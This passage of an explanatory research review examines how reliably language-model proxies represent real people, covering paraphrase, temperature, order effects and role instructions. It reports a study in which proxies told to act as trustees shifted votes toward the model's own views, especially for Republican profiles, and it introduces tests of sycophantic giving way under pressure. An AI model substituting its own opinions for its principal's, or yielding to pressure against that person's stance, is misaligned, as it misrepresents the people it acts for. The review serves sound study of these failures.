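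These scores are not directly comparable with Bang and colleagues' figures. The audit measured the reliability of scale scores, which combine answers to several questions, so random errors partly cancel out. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, k questions that each have reliability r give a scale with reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Six questions with a reliability of 0.5 each therefore give a scale with a reliability of 0.86, close to the audit's median. A party to an agreement usually faces one proposed rule at a time, so the reliability of single questions is more relevant.

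Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call high reliability necessary but not sufficient. In their results, Mistral Large 3 had a retest score of 0.92, but a statistical model trained on its simulated employees predicted real employees' performance worse than guessing the average would have.

The highest figures come from Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) traits, using three prompt formats and 50 runs of each combination. In every run the model described a typical workday and then filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the models also scored the descriptions without seeing the instructions. The assigned level explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% of the variance in the ratings. About 7%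 of the variance in each came from differences between runs that the assigned level, the model and the format did not explain.

### Why strongly typed personas hold steady

Much of that 92.3% comes from how far apart the three personas were, with average scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. If each score varied around its average with a standard deviation of 3 points, personas this far apart would account for 94% of the variance. With the same noise, three personas averaging 16, 18 and 20 would account for only 23%. The parties to an agreement are more likely to resemble the second group, since people negotiating over a rule often differ only in degree.

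The moderate persona was also the least steady. Its questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for the low persona and 2.6 for the high one. The researchers suggest that extreme descriptions give a model clearer anchors, while "moderate" leaves more room for interpretation. Prompt format explained only 0.5% of the variance overall, but the moderate persona's average rose from 15.1 with numerical trait ratings to 21.1 with words such as "frequently". A variance share calculated across very different personas can hide a shift that would matter a good deal to someone with moderate traits.

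Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, repeated the experiment with simulated students and five models, and found a similar pattern. Scores for the high persona had a standard deviation of 1.8, against 5.0 for the moderate one, although these figures combine differences between models and prompts with differences between runs. Models told only "You are a student" averaged 18.2 on the questionnaire and the moderate persona averaged 18.0, so a moderate description may produce much the same score as no description.

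Strongly typed dossiers also come close to stating the answer, as when a dossier says that someone constantly struggles to pay attention and the questionnaire then asks about attention. *Answering the persona, not the person* measured how much models rely on such closely related facts, using dossiers built from 14,000 real European respondents. For a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the respondent's stated concern for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, compared with 25% for the real respondents' answers.

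A basic political dossier contains no fact closely related to veterans' care or banking regulation, so the model has to infer an answer from party and background. Adding such a fact doesn't guarantee steady answers. On Qwen, Bang and colleagues' dossiers with an explicit position on every issue were hardly more reliable than the basic ones (54% against 52%) until the researchers sharpened the answers. How widely a model spreads its probabilities across the possible answers seems to matter at least as much as what the dossier contains.

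Even a strongly typed persona can fade during a conversation. In *Stable Personas*, questionnaire scores barely changed over 18 turns of neutral conversation, but ratings of how the high persona came across fell by 3.5 points. In the follow-up, these ratings fell by 4.0 points in open conversation, but by only 0.1 when fixed questions kept returning to relevant situations. The ratings may have fallen because later turns offered fewer occasions for the traits to appear. Still, after a long deliberation, a proxy's questionnaire answers could match the position in its dossier even though it had stopped arguing for that position some time before.

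### What temperature zero settles

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested whether setting the temperature to zero stops a proxy from changing its answer, using simulated psychiatric patients. Four inexpensive models completed a depression questionnaire for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, 30 times per prompt. At the models' default settings, two runs of the same prompt put the patient in different severity categories about a third of the time. In about one pair of runs in five, one score was in the range for watchful waiting and the other in the range for treatment.

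Answers for transgender patients varied more than those for other patients with equally severe symptoms. If proxies in an agreement behaved similarly, some groups' representation would depend more on chance than others'.

Keough then repeated 12 of the combinations at temperature zero. The rate of category changes fell by 36 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, but the drop on GLM-4.7 was too small to distinguish from zero. Where the rate fell most, the model often returned the same total on every run. Keough attributes this to the removal of sampling randomness rather than to steadier judgement.

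In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 models either rejected or ignored a request for temperature zero, so their answers were still sampled randomly under the provider's settings. Even where the setting works, small differences in how graphics processors round numbers can change the output, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes.

The answer a proxy repeats at temperature zero may not be the one it gives most often under ordinary sampling, because the software picks the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable stance. Suppose the scientist's proxy writes a short reason before its verdict on the rule about protected files. Under ordinary sampling, it opens with privacy 40% of the time and then always rejects the rule. It opens with teamwork 30% of the time and urgency 30% of the time, and always accepts the rule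 in both cases. It therefore accepts the rule in 60% of runs, but at temperature zero it opens with privacy every time and always rejects the rule.

Making each model's answers repeatable does not make different models agree. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* had models choose destinations, and at temperature zero the correlation between different models' choices was only 0.056. Two proxies of the same scientist, built on different models, could each give the same answer every time and still contradict each other, and the temperature setting would give no reason to prefer either.

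Checks on group-level statistics are likely to miss these problems. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared three temperatures and found that the sample's averages and spreads hardly changed. Individual simulated respondents' answers changed considerably more, although they remained strongly correlated across temperatures.

Instead of setting the temperature to zero, a researcher can ask the question many times and take the most common answer. This at least shows how much the proxy's answers vary, but it can take many runs. In Keough's study, a single run matched the most common category for its prompt 75% of the time. Reaching 90% took five runs on DeepSeek-V3 and seven on Gemini-3-Flash, and 15 runs were not enough on the other two models.

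More runs give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, which may not be what the person would say. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the variation between GPT-5-mini's runs was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their profiles did not explain. The correlation between a simulated answer and the matching person's answer was 0.26 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for Gemini. A conventional statistical model trained on real answers and given the same profiles reached 0.44. Averaging more runs would remove the small random part of the simulated answer, but it cannot add information about the person that the profile lacks.

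## Changing the wording of the question and of the person's description

A proxy that answers one prompt the same way twenty times may still change its answer when someone rephrases the prompt. The reworded retest by Bang and colleagues lowered reliability on both Qwen and the steadier Gemma. For the ordinary methods, reliability fell from 61–98% of the human level to 37–89%. For simulated people with invented deviations, it fell from 124% to 101%.

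A user can reword the question, the dossier, or the instruction that gives the model its role. Rewording the question should not change the stance if the proposal stays the same, and neither should rewriting the dossier if the facts stay the same. A new role instruction is harder to judge because it may change the task, for example from predicting what the person would say to judging what would be good for them.

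### The question

The best comparison between simulated and real respondents uses news messages, which do more than reword a question. In an experiment by Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo, people rated federal spending in five areas after seeing a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, while a control group saw none of these messages. Bang and colleagues simulated 400 respondents for each message and measured how far the average rating moved, in standard deviations of the real control group's ratings.

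When the message and the spending area were on the same topic, real people's ratings moved by 0.10 standard deviations. The ratings of simulated people with the basic dossier moved by 0.64 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma. If ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a shift of 0.64 would move them to the 74th.

Qwen's simulated effects followed roughly the same pattern as the human ones, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 20 combinations of message and spending area, so most of the error was in their size. A pollster with some human data could scale the effects down. This would not correct a single proxy's vote, because nobody knows how much of that proxy's shift is excess, and a vote to "accept" or "reject" can't be scaled.

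Sharpening made simulated people more consistent when the prompt stayed the same, but it made this problem worse. On Qwen, it raised the calibrated effect from 0.69 to 0.73 standard deviations and the typical error across the 20 effects from 0.48 to 0.70. Invented deviations, without sharpening or calibration, reduced the effect to 0.39 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma, which is still three to four times the human figure.

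News messages can contain real considerations, so a faithful proxy should change its answers a little after reading them. The experiment therefore measures overreaction rather than how often answers flip between equivalent wordings. It is still relevant to agreements, since drafters often put an explanation or example above a proposed rule.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of pure paraphrases in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave 25 openly available models two personality questionnaires with 71 questions in total, each answered on a five-point scale. They used 250 random orders of the questions and 100 paraphrases of each question. A Qwen model wrote the paraphrases, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Except in the reasoning test, they set the temperature to zero, so almost all the variation came from the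 changed prompts.

Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. A model that gives nine answers of 4 and one of 5 has a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation hardly matters if both answers count as agreement, but it could decide a vote if the cutoff lies between 4 and 5.

In one part of the study, the researchers gave the models personas such as a Buddhist monk, a teacher and a person with schizophrenia, and shuffled the questions. The monk's answers varied less than the default assistant's, while those of the persona with schizophrenia varied more. The paraphrase test used only the default assistant. Paraphrasing increased variation significantly more than shuffling did in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The study shows that large models can be sensitive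 to paraphrase, but it doesn't show how much a detailed dossier would steady their answers, because none of the personas represented a real individual.

The test of reasoning also used the default assistant. Models that reasoned in writing before they answered varied more between runs than versions that answered directly. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the variation grew with the amount of reasoning, even though the models assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model's justifications differ between runs and lead it to different answers. The scientist's proxy in the earlier example behaved this way when it rejected the rule only in runs that opened with privacy. The researchers also shuffled the questions and set the temperature at 0.6, so the test can't show how much reasoning adds to the effect of wording.

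Paraphrasing questions can change a conclusion drawn from the answers even when the answers themselves change little. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a 62-item political questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back. Average answers to the official and paraphrased versions remained strongly correlated. But on economic questions, only one of five models showed a robust shift in a particular direction between Spanish and English with the official wording, compared with four with the paraphrases. The models again gave their own answers rather than simulating a person.

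A researcher can test whether a rewording affects the simulated person or just the underlying model by asking each version of the question with and without the person's description. If the rewording changes the answer just as much without the description, the change probably comes from the model's own response to the words. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* compared answers with and without a description, but used only one wording.

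A proxy can also respond too little to changes in wording. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes work by Schröder and colleagues in which slight edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People adjusted their judgements, but the models gave the original and edited scenarios nearly identical ratings. A proxy with this fault would pass a paraphrase test but miss the difference between a rule that an AI assistant *may* open a colleague's protected file and a rule that it *must*. A good test of wording therefore includes some edits that should change the answer.

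### The dossier

A dossier can present the same fact about a person in several forms. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled categories ("a person of race Hispanic, and gender female") and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). It tested five open models on self-descriptions, social media biographies and 100 survey questions. Names generally produced less stereotyped text and a closer match to the group's survey answers. A surname only implies ethnicity, so the three forms don't carry quite the same information. The study simulated groups rather than particular people, but it gives some reason to worry about dossiers that begin with a list of demographic labels.

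Smaller changes to a description may alter the size of an effect more than its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice that models wrote in a given language with advice they wrote under a persona associated with that language. It also tested two other versions of the persona, one who "grew up using" the language and one who "currently" used it. Across the three versions, 14 of 17 linguistic differences kept the same direction, and the three that reversed were not statistically significant, but the sizes of the differences changed with the wording. The consistent directions are reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether a difference exists, but less so for a bargain in which the size of each party's gain matters.

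In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used dossiers to simulate 500 real members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They tested 60 combinations of model, amount of information, dossier format and reasoning. Each full dossier contained 38 demographic facts and 728 other answers, and the models predicted answers to 183 further questions. Near misses on numerical and ordered scales earned partial credit. For example, a prediction of 6 scored 83% when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale.

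The comparison of formats comes closest to a test of wording. One format kept the person's earlier answers in question-and-answer form, and the other condensed them into a narrative summary. The table gives the results for full dossiers. The correlation measures how well the simulation reproduced differences between people's answers to the same question.

| Model | Reasons first | Accuracy, summary | Accuracy, dialogue | Correlation, summary | Correlation, dialogue |
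|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | No | 75.9% | 76.2% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 | Yes | 74.3% | 76.7% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | No | 72.5% | 77.3% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | 70.3% | 78.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 | No | 65.7% | 75.5% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Ministral 3 | Yes | 67.8% | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The dialogue was more accurate in every row, though for Qwen 3 the difference was small. The dialogue also used almost three times as much text. One reason for its advantage is that summaries lose differences of degree. One participant chose the lowest of six points, "Does not apply at all", for a statement about reacting with annoyance when others take her attention away. The summary reduced this to the statement that she does not react with annoyance. If she had chosen the second-lowest point, a summary might well have used the same sentence. For the scientist's proxy, a similar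 loss could turn "I'd mind a little" into "objects to others opening files".

Kinzinger and Hartmann did not report flip rates, but their accuracy scores set a lower limit on how far the answers moved. On a scale, the scores of two predictions against the same true answer can't differ by more than the distance between the predictions. Where the choices have no order, the score can change only if the answer changes. Ministral's gain of 9.8 points without reasoning therefore means that its answers moved by an average of at least about 10% of the scale, counting a change of category as 100%. The true figure could be much higher, because improvements and new errors cancel out in the average. For the same reason, Qwen's small gain doesn't prove that its answers stayed the same.

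Adding information differs from rewording because a faithful proxy should respond to new facts. Using the full dossier instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average and the correlation by 0.22. Much of the accuracy didn't depend on the person. Qwen scored 65% to 66% with an empty dossier, because many questions have an answer that most people give. Selecting the facts that best distinguished people worked no better than selecting the same number at random. This suggests that two dossiers of equal length would give about the same accuracy across a population, though they could still lead to different stances for the same person.

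Reasoning before answering raised the correlation for Qwen and Gemma across the whole experiment but barely changed accuracy. This is compatible with Tosato and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes repeated answers vary more. A model that uses several facts may distinguish better between two people but still weight those facts differently from run to run.

Cummins examined how much a researcher's reasonable choices can change the verdict on a simulation. In the larger test, Cummins revisited a well-known experiment by Argyle and colleagues, using 500 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies survey. For each respondent, a model predicted one of 11 answers or characteristics from others, such as vote choice from church attendance and party. Cummins then calculated how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the real and simulated data, and correlated the two sets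 of associations.

The 66 configurations differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of information and the style of the dossier (interview, narrative or bullet points). Among the 53 that produced enough usable answers, correlations with the human associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original study's simulated data scored 0.72. A researcher who tried only one configuration could therefore have concluded that the simulation worked well or badly.

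That range reflects more than differences in wording. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo with a narrative dossier, full information and a temperature of 1.5. The worst used Llama 3.3 with an interview-style dossier, less information and a temperature of zero. No single format consistently performed best, and five of the ten best configurations used the reduced dossier. The scores also measure associations across a sample, so a configuration could score well and still misrepresent many individuals in the sample.

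### The role instruction

Researchers have several ways of telling a model to adopt a person's point of view. Lutz and colleagues drew on 47 earlier papers and compared a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview in which the person has already answered questions about gender and race. The interview format tended to reduce stereotyping and improve the match with survey answers. All three formats are meant to elicit the same point of view, so a proxy's stance should stay the same whichever one is used.

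*From Delegates to Trustees* tests a change in what the model is supposed to do. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters, and four models voted on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they rated from 0 to 100 how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the voter over different periods, and the researchers calculated the vote from these ratings. In one version, the value of each vote was

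U = α·u_short + (1 − α)·u_long

where u_short and u_long are the short-term and long-term ratings and α is the weight on the short term. The trustee chose the vote with the higher U. Another version divided the next 30 years into six periods and discounted the later ones.

Suppose the model rates a yes vote at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 40. If the short term has weight α and the long term 1 − α, yes scores 80 − 50α and no scores 40 + 20α. The trustee then votes yes if α is below about 0.57, so whoever sets α can decide the vote without changing the biography or the ratings.

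The researchers also asked each model for its own view of the policies, without asking it to represent a voter. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, GPT-4o's delegate votes matched its own view 63% of the time, while its trustee votes matched 83% of the time when the long term had most of the weight. Agreement also rose for the other three models, by 11 to 15 percentage points.

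The proxies for Republican voters changed most. Averaged over the models, their votes on contested policies matched the model's own view 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee instruction, so at least 43% of these votes changed sides. For Democrats, the match fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The trustee instruction thus removed much of the political difference between the two groups, mainly by moving the Republican proxies' votes toward the model's own opinion.

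On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' views. Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. This could reflect better judgement about voters' interests, but it could also reflect a pull towards the models' own default views, which matched the experts' on every one of these policies. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them which vote they would endorse.

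A difference between the two roles isn't necessarily instability, because people sometimes vote against what they believe are their long-term interests. The difference becomes a problem when the person has authorised a delegate and the prompt asks for a trustee. The study used an explicit calculation of interests, so it doesn't show how much a passing phrase such as "consider what would be best for her" would change a proxy's answers.

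### Averaging over wordings

If there is no reason to prefer one wording, a researcher can ask the question in several ways and average the answers. Helm and Priebe provide a statistical model that shows when this helps. The log-odds that simulated person i says yes to wording j are

logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij

where p_i is the person's baseline probability of saying yes, u_j is a push that wording j gives to everyone, and ε_ij is its additional effect on that person. Let ρ be the share of the wording variance that comes from the common push. If the total wording variance is 1, then averaging over N people and M wordings reduces it to ρ/M + (1 − ρ)/(NM).

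With ρ = 0.5, ten proxies and one wording, the remaining variance is 0.55. Increasing the panel to 100 proxies reduces it only to 0.505, while using ten wordings with the original ten proxies reduces it to 0.055. A larger panel is therefore a poor substitute for more wordings. For a single proxy, the variance is 1/M, so ten wordings remove 90% of it.

Some evidence suggests that averaging can also work across broader choices. In a smaller study of 85 people, Cummins tried 252 ways of simulating the correlation between belief in a just world and racial preferences. The estimates that could be calculated ran from −0.40 to 0.78, but their average was 0.21, close to the human value of 0.26. However, this is only one correlation, and the human value was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

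Averaging over wordings can't remove an error they all share. *From Delegates to Trustees* averaged over five delegate prompts and six trustee prompts, yet the shift towards the models' own views remained. If a proxy overreacts to any mention of crime, averaging its answers to ten paraphrases that all mention crime will make the result more precise but won't remove the overreaction.

The average also depends on which wordings it includes. Suppose the scientist's proxy accepts the rule about protected files 90% of the time when the wording emphasises helping colleagues, and 30% of the time when it emphasises access without permission. With eight wordings of the first kind and two of the second, average acceptance is 78%. With two of the first and eight of the second, it is 42%. Every wording in both lists could state the rule accurately. Dropping the disputed wording from the 80-run example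 had a similar effect.

A researcher could instead look for the wording that best predicts answers the person has already given. Cummins tried this by choosing the best configuration on half of the real respondents and testing it on the other half. It worked fairly well with 500 respondents, where the correlation with the human associations fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with 85 respondents. The chosen configuration almost exactly matched the human correlation in the first half (0.169 against 0.165), but it gave −0.02 in the second half, where the human correlation was 0.36. One person's dossier may contain only a few answers on related questions, so a wording chosen to fit them could easily fit by chance.

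Cummins recommends that researchers map the plausible configurations, ideally register them before looking at the results, and report how the conclusion varies across them. If the parties to an agreement fixed the list of wordings in advance, a drafter could not drop the ones that produced an unwelcome answer. The parties would still have to agree on what goes on the list, and a party that expects its proxy to respond to the word "permission" has an interest in how often that word appears.

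## Changing the order of options, questions and facts

After the parties have fixed the wordings, someone still has to choose the order of the options, questions and facts, and that order can change the stance. The answer options can start with "accept" or "reject", the question can follow other questions, and the dossier can open with the person's job or with their views on privacy. Reordering leaves every sentence intact, so there is less room to dispute whether two versions mean the same thing.

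### Answer options

In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress-tested eight open-weight models with 1,235 opinion questions. Each question had five reworded answer scales and six option orders, and the researchers used four label formats. They tested two versions of each model, the base version, before its training as an assistant, and an instruction-tuned version.

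The base models favoured options near the top of the list, reacted to the labels and made formatting errors. Sometimes they took opposite sides on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. When the options were in random order, removing the labels made the tuned models even more consistent. With labels, a model has to keep track of whether "B" means "agree" or "disagree" in each version.

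The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), the small model Phi-3 answered 193 survey questions as a member of each of ten groups, such as women, Germans or conservatives. Reversing the options moved the groups' average answers by 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, always towards the options listed later. *AuAu* (2026), which audits models for authoritarian attitudes, found an average change of only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models answering for themselves leaned towards the first option by just 2.1 percentage points.

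*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures sensitivity to order question by question, because opposite effects on different questions can cancel out in the average. The direction of the order effect can also depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5-mini's answers to follow-up questions favoured the first option when it restated its view in an open-ended answer and the last when it answered yes or no. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's order bias once and subtract it from all its answers.

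### Earlier questions

The main evidence on question order comes from *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, whose personas were synthetic profiles rather than proxies for real people. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 36 questions about media and technology in a single call, so earlier questions and answers could influence later ones. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a current platform that also runs fixed surveys in one call.

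The Korean researchers compared 1,141 personas across three passes in the usual order and one pass in which each persona received its own random order. The table gives results for five of the eight services in the survey:

| Service | Use, usual order | Use, repeated | Use, random order | Changed answer on repeat | Changed answer in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 31.9% | 60.1% | 13.6% | 32.1% |
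| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 40.5% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Video streaming | 64.1% | 63.5% | 62.7% | 6.2% | 10.3% |

In the repeated pass, which used an unchanged prompt, up to 14% of personas changed an answer. Random sampling could therefore have produced some of the changes in the random-order pass, where up to 32% of personas changed an answer.

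Subtracting one figure from the other understates the share of personas whose answers changed because of the order. Both maxima come from the question on short-form video, so they are comparable, and the difference is 18.5 percentage points. But reported use rose by 26.7 points, which would require at least 26.7% of personas to switch to "yes". (The researchers weighted the rates by age and sex, so this comparison is approximate.) For paid subscriptions, subtraction gives 3.4 points, although reported use rose by 9.6.

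Subtraction fails because the new order changes the noise as well as the answers. On the repeat, roughly 6% of personas switched to "yes" for short-form video and 8% to "no". In the random-order pass, roughly 29% switched to "yes" and 3% to "no".

The same thing happens with a single persona. Suppose it says "yes" 30% of the time in the usual order and 60% of the time in a new one. Two runs in the usual order disagree 42% of the time, and a run in the usual order disagrees with a run in the new order 54% of the time. The difference is 12 points, although the probability of "yes" rose by 30 points. The researchers could have obtained the second control described earlier by repeating each persona's random order, but they ran it only once.

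An average can hide individual changes. For video streaming, the overall rate did not change significantly, but more personas changed their answers when the order was random than on the repeat. Anyone using one of those personas as a proxy would have seen a different stance.

Random order also made the simulation somewhat more accurate, reducing the average error across the eight services from 16.8 to 14.8 points, though reported use of short-form video remained 9.7 points below the real survey's figure. The researchers suspect that the low rate is partly due to the short-form video question's usual place, right after questions on streaming and YouTube. They tested order only on Gemini. In repeated runs of the usual questionnaire, random variation accounted for about 16% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 66% in those of EXAONE, a Korean model, so noise needs to be measured separately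 for each model.

They also tested the wording of the short-form question on both models. The original question called short-form video an "OTT service", a term Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. The new version dropped the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok. Reported use rose from 31.6% to 76.8% on Gemini and from 52.9% to 81.3% on EXAONE. So many EXAONE responses were unusable that its true increase could be as small as 11 percentage points.

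These increases look larger than the effect of order, but they are not directly comparable with it, because the researchers counted short-form answers only from personas who said they used streaming services in the order test and from all personas in the wording test. They also did not combine the new wording with a random order, so the effects may overlap.

### The QQ equality

People's answers depend on question order too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When Clinton came first, 50% of respondents called him honest, compared with 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Yet the share of respondents who gave different answers for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

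This regularity is the QQ (quantum question) equality. For yes-or-no questions A and B, let p_AB be the probability of a pair of answers when A comes first, and p_BA the probability when B comes first. Then

q = [p_AB(A yes, B no) + p_AB(A no, B yes)] − [p_BA(A yes, B no) + p_BA(A no, B yes)]

The equality holds when q = 0. Wang and colleagues found that it held closely across 72 human datasets, most of them from national surveys.

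As an invented example, 100 people consider whether an AI assistant may open a colleague's protected file and whether it may read the colleague's calendar. Another 100 consider the calendar first. The table shows the first group and two possible results for the second:

| Order | Accept both | File only | Calendar only | Neither | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File first | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
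| Calendar first, equality holds | 55 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Calendar first, equality fails | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 50 |

In both calendar-first results, support for the file rule rises from 50 to 60 and support for the calendar rule rises from 60 to 80, but q is 0 in one and 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 in the other. A researcher who recorded only the totals for each rule would miss this difference.

The equality comes from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, but Kang shows that a habit of repeating one's first answer can also produce it. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the rates of "yes" when each question comes first, the two answers differ with probability (1 − r)[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]. This probability is the same in either order. A language model can therefore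 satisfy the equality without arriving at its answers the way people do.

Kang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the first answer, inserted each possible answer into the conversation, and then read the probabilities for the second answer. Thirteen pairs violated the equality by more than the audit's tolerance of 0.02.

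But in 17 of the 18 pairs the answers were *saturated*, meaning that more than half of the readings put over 99% of the probability on one option. Seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated when the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent from a particular year. When answers are saturated, reversing one near-certain answer can move q almost as far as it can go. On one pair, adding the respondent's role changed q from −0.01 to −1.00.

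Swapping the letters A and B between the options changed the verdict on the equality for four of 13 pairs. Kang therefore warns researchers to check how spread out a model's probabilities are before treating them like a distribution of survey answers. A proxy's 99% probability of "accept" is weak evidence of a firm stance if relabeling the same options can produce a 99% probability of "reject". The audit covered only one small model, so it can't show how often larger ones violate the equality.

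### Balancing the orders

The usual remedy is to use each order equally often. Williams and colleagues reversed the options in half of their samples and converted all the answers to the same scale. If putting "accept" first adds 10 points to the acceptance rate and putting it last subtracts 10, the two effects cancel in the average.

Averaging the two orders may not fully cancel the tilt when it acts on the odds. Suppose a proxy with no tilt would accept 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If putting "accept" first multiplies the odds by 9 and putting it last divides them by 9, the proxy accepts 98.8% of the time in one order and 50% in the other. The average is 74%, not 90%. This may help explain why research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* found that correcting for order pushes models' survey answers towards an even spread.

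Balancing also can't establish one proxy's stance. As with the wordings in the 80-run example, an average of 50% could come from a proxy that always switches sides when the order changes or from one that is evenly divided in both orders. Reporting the two orders separately distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show which of the order-dependent proxy's answers the scientist would give.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) gave each simulated respondent its own shuffled order of personal attributes, questions and any options without a natural order. The effects of order can then cancel across the sample, but each respondent's answers still reflect the order it received. Even with this shuffling, all six models tested under the main settings covered the range of real respondents less well than a simple baseline that used the real totals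 to draw each answer independently.

Researchers also cannot test every order. *Stance Drift* (2026) makes this point about answer options, and even five options have 120 possible orders. The 36 questions in the Korean survey have more than 10⁴¹.

### Facts in the dossier

Few studies have directly tested the effect of the order of a dossier's contents. *Answering the persona, not the person* used only one order, and its authors acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The prompts in *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) vary sentence order and wording together, so the effect of order alone is unclear.

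The closest evidence comes from *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), which turned the survey histories of 100 people into three-part profiles of each person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. The profiles raised accuracy over the raw transcript by 1.27 percentage points on GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 on GPT-5.4-mini. Removing the section headings made no detectable difference.

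Most of the gain came from the section on preferences, which was also the last section before the questions. Its content, its position, or both may have helped. To separate these effects, a researcher could move the section to the top without changing its text. Similarly, for the scientist's proxy, a researcher could move the remarks about privacy from the start of the dossier to the end and run both versions several times.

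### Agendas

An agreement with several proposals needs an agenda, which sets the order of the questions. In one of Kang's pairs, the model had a 38.7% probability of saying "yes" to both questions in one order and essentially never did so in the other. This pair satisfied the QQ equality, because the two answers always matched in both orders. If the questions had been proposed rules, the person setting the agenda could have decided whether the pair had any chance of passing.

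Order can also change how much an issue matters to someone. In a human survey analysed in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), putting one question first raised the importance respondents gave its issue by about 8 percentage points, while their ideal answers moved only weakly. If proxies react similarly, the order of an agenda could change a bargain without turning anyone against a proposal, because parties give up more on issues that seem less important to them.

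Some order effects are reasonable. If the parties have already adopted a rule that the assistant must notify the owner of any file it opens, the scientist may have less reason to reject access to protected files. A faithful proxy should take that rule into account, but it should not change its stance merely because someone mentioned notification earlier without the parties deciding anything.

Asking the proxy about each proposal in a new conversation removes the influence of earlier questions, but its answers then can't reflect how the rules work together. The drafter can instead describe which rules are already in force and ask about each complete package separately. The drafter would still need to vary the order of the rules within each package.

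## Disagreeing with the simulated person

If another party tells the scientist's proxy that it is wrong to reject the rule about protected files, but gives no reason, the proxy should keep its stance unless the scientist would have given way. Training that favours agreement may make the proxy give way even when the scientist would not.

### How a pressure test works

A pressure test starts with a question and the model's first answer, which researchers call the committed answer. The researcher then adds a scripted reply and asks the model to answer again. A control run omits the reply but is otherwise identical. If the scientist's proxy switches its answer in 30 of 100 runs with the reply and in 12 of 100 without it, the reply raises the switch rate by 18 percentage points.

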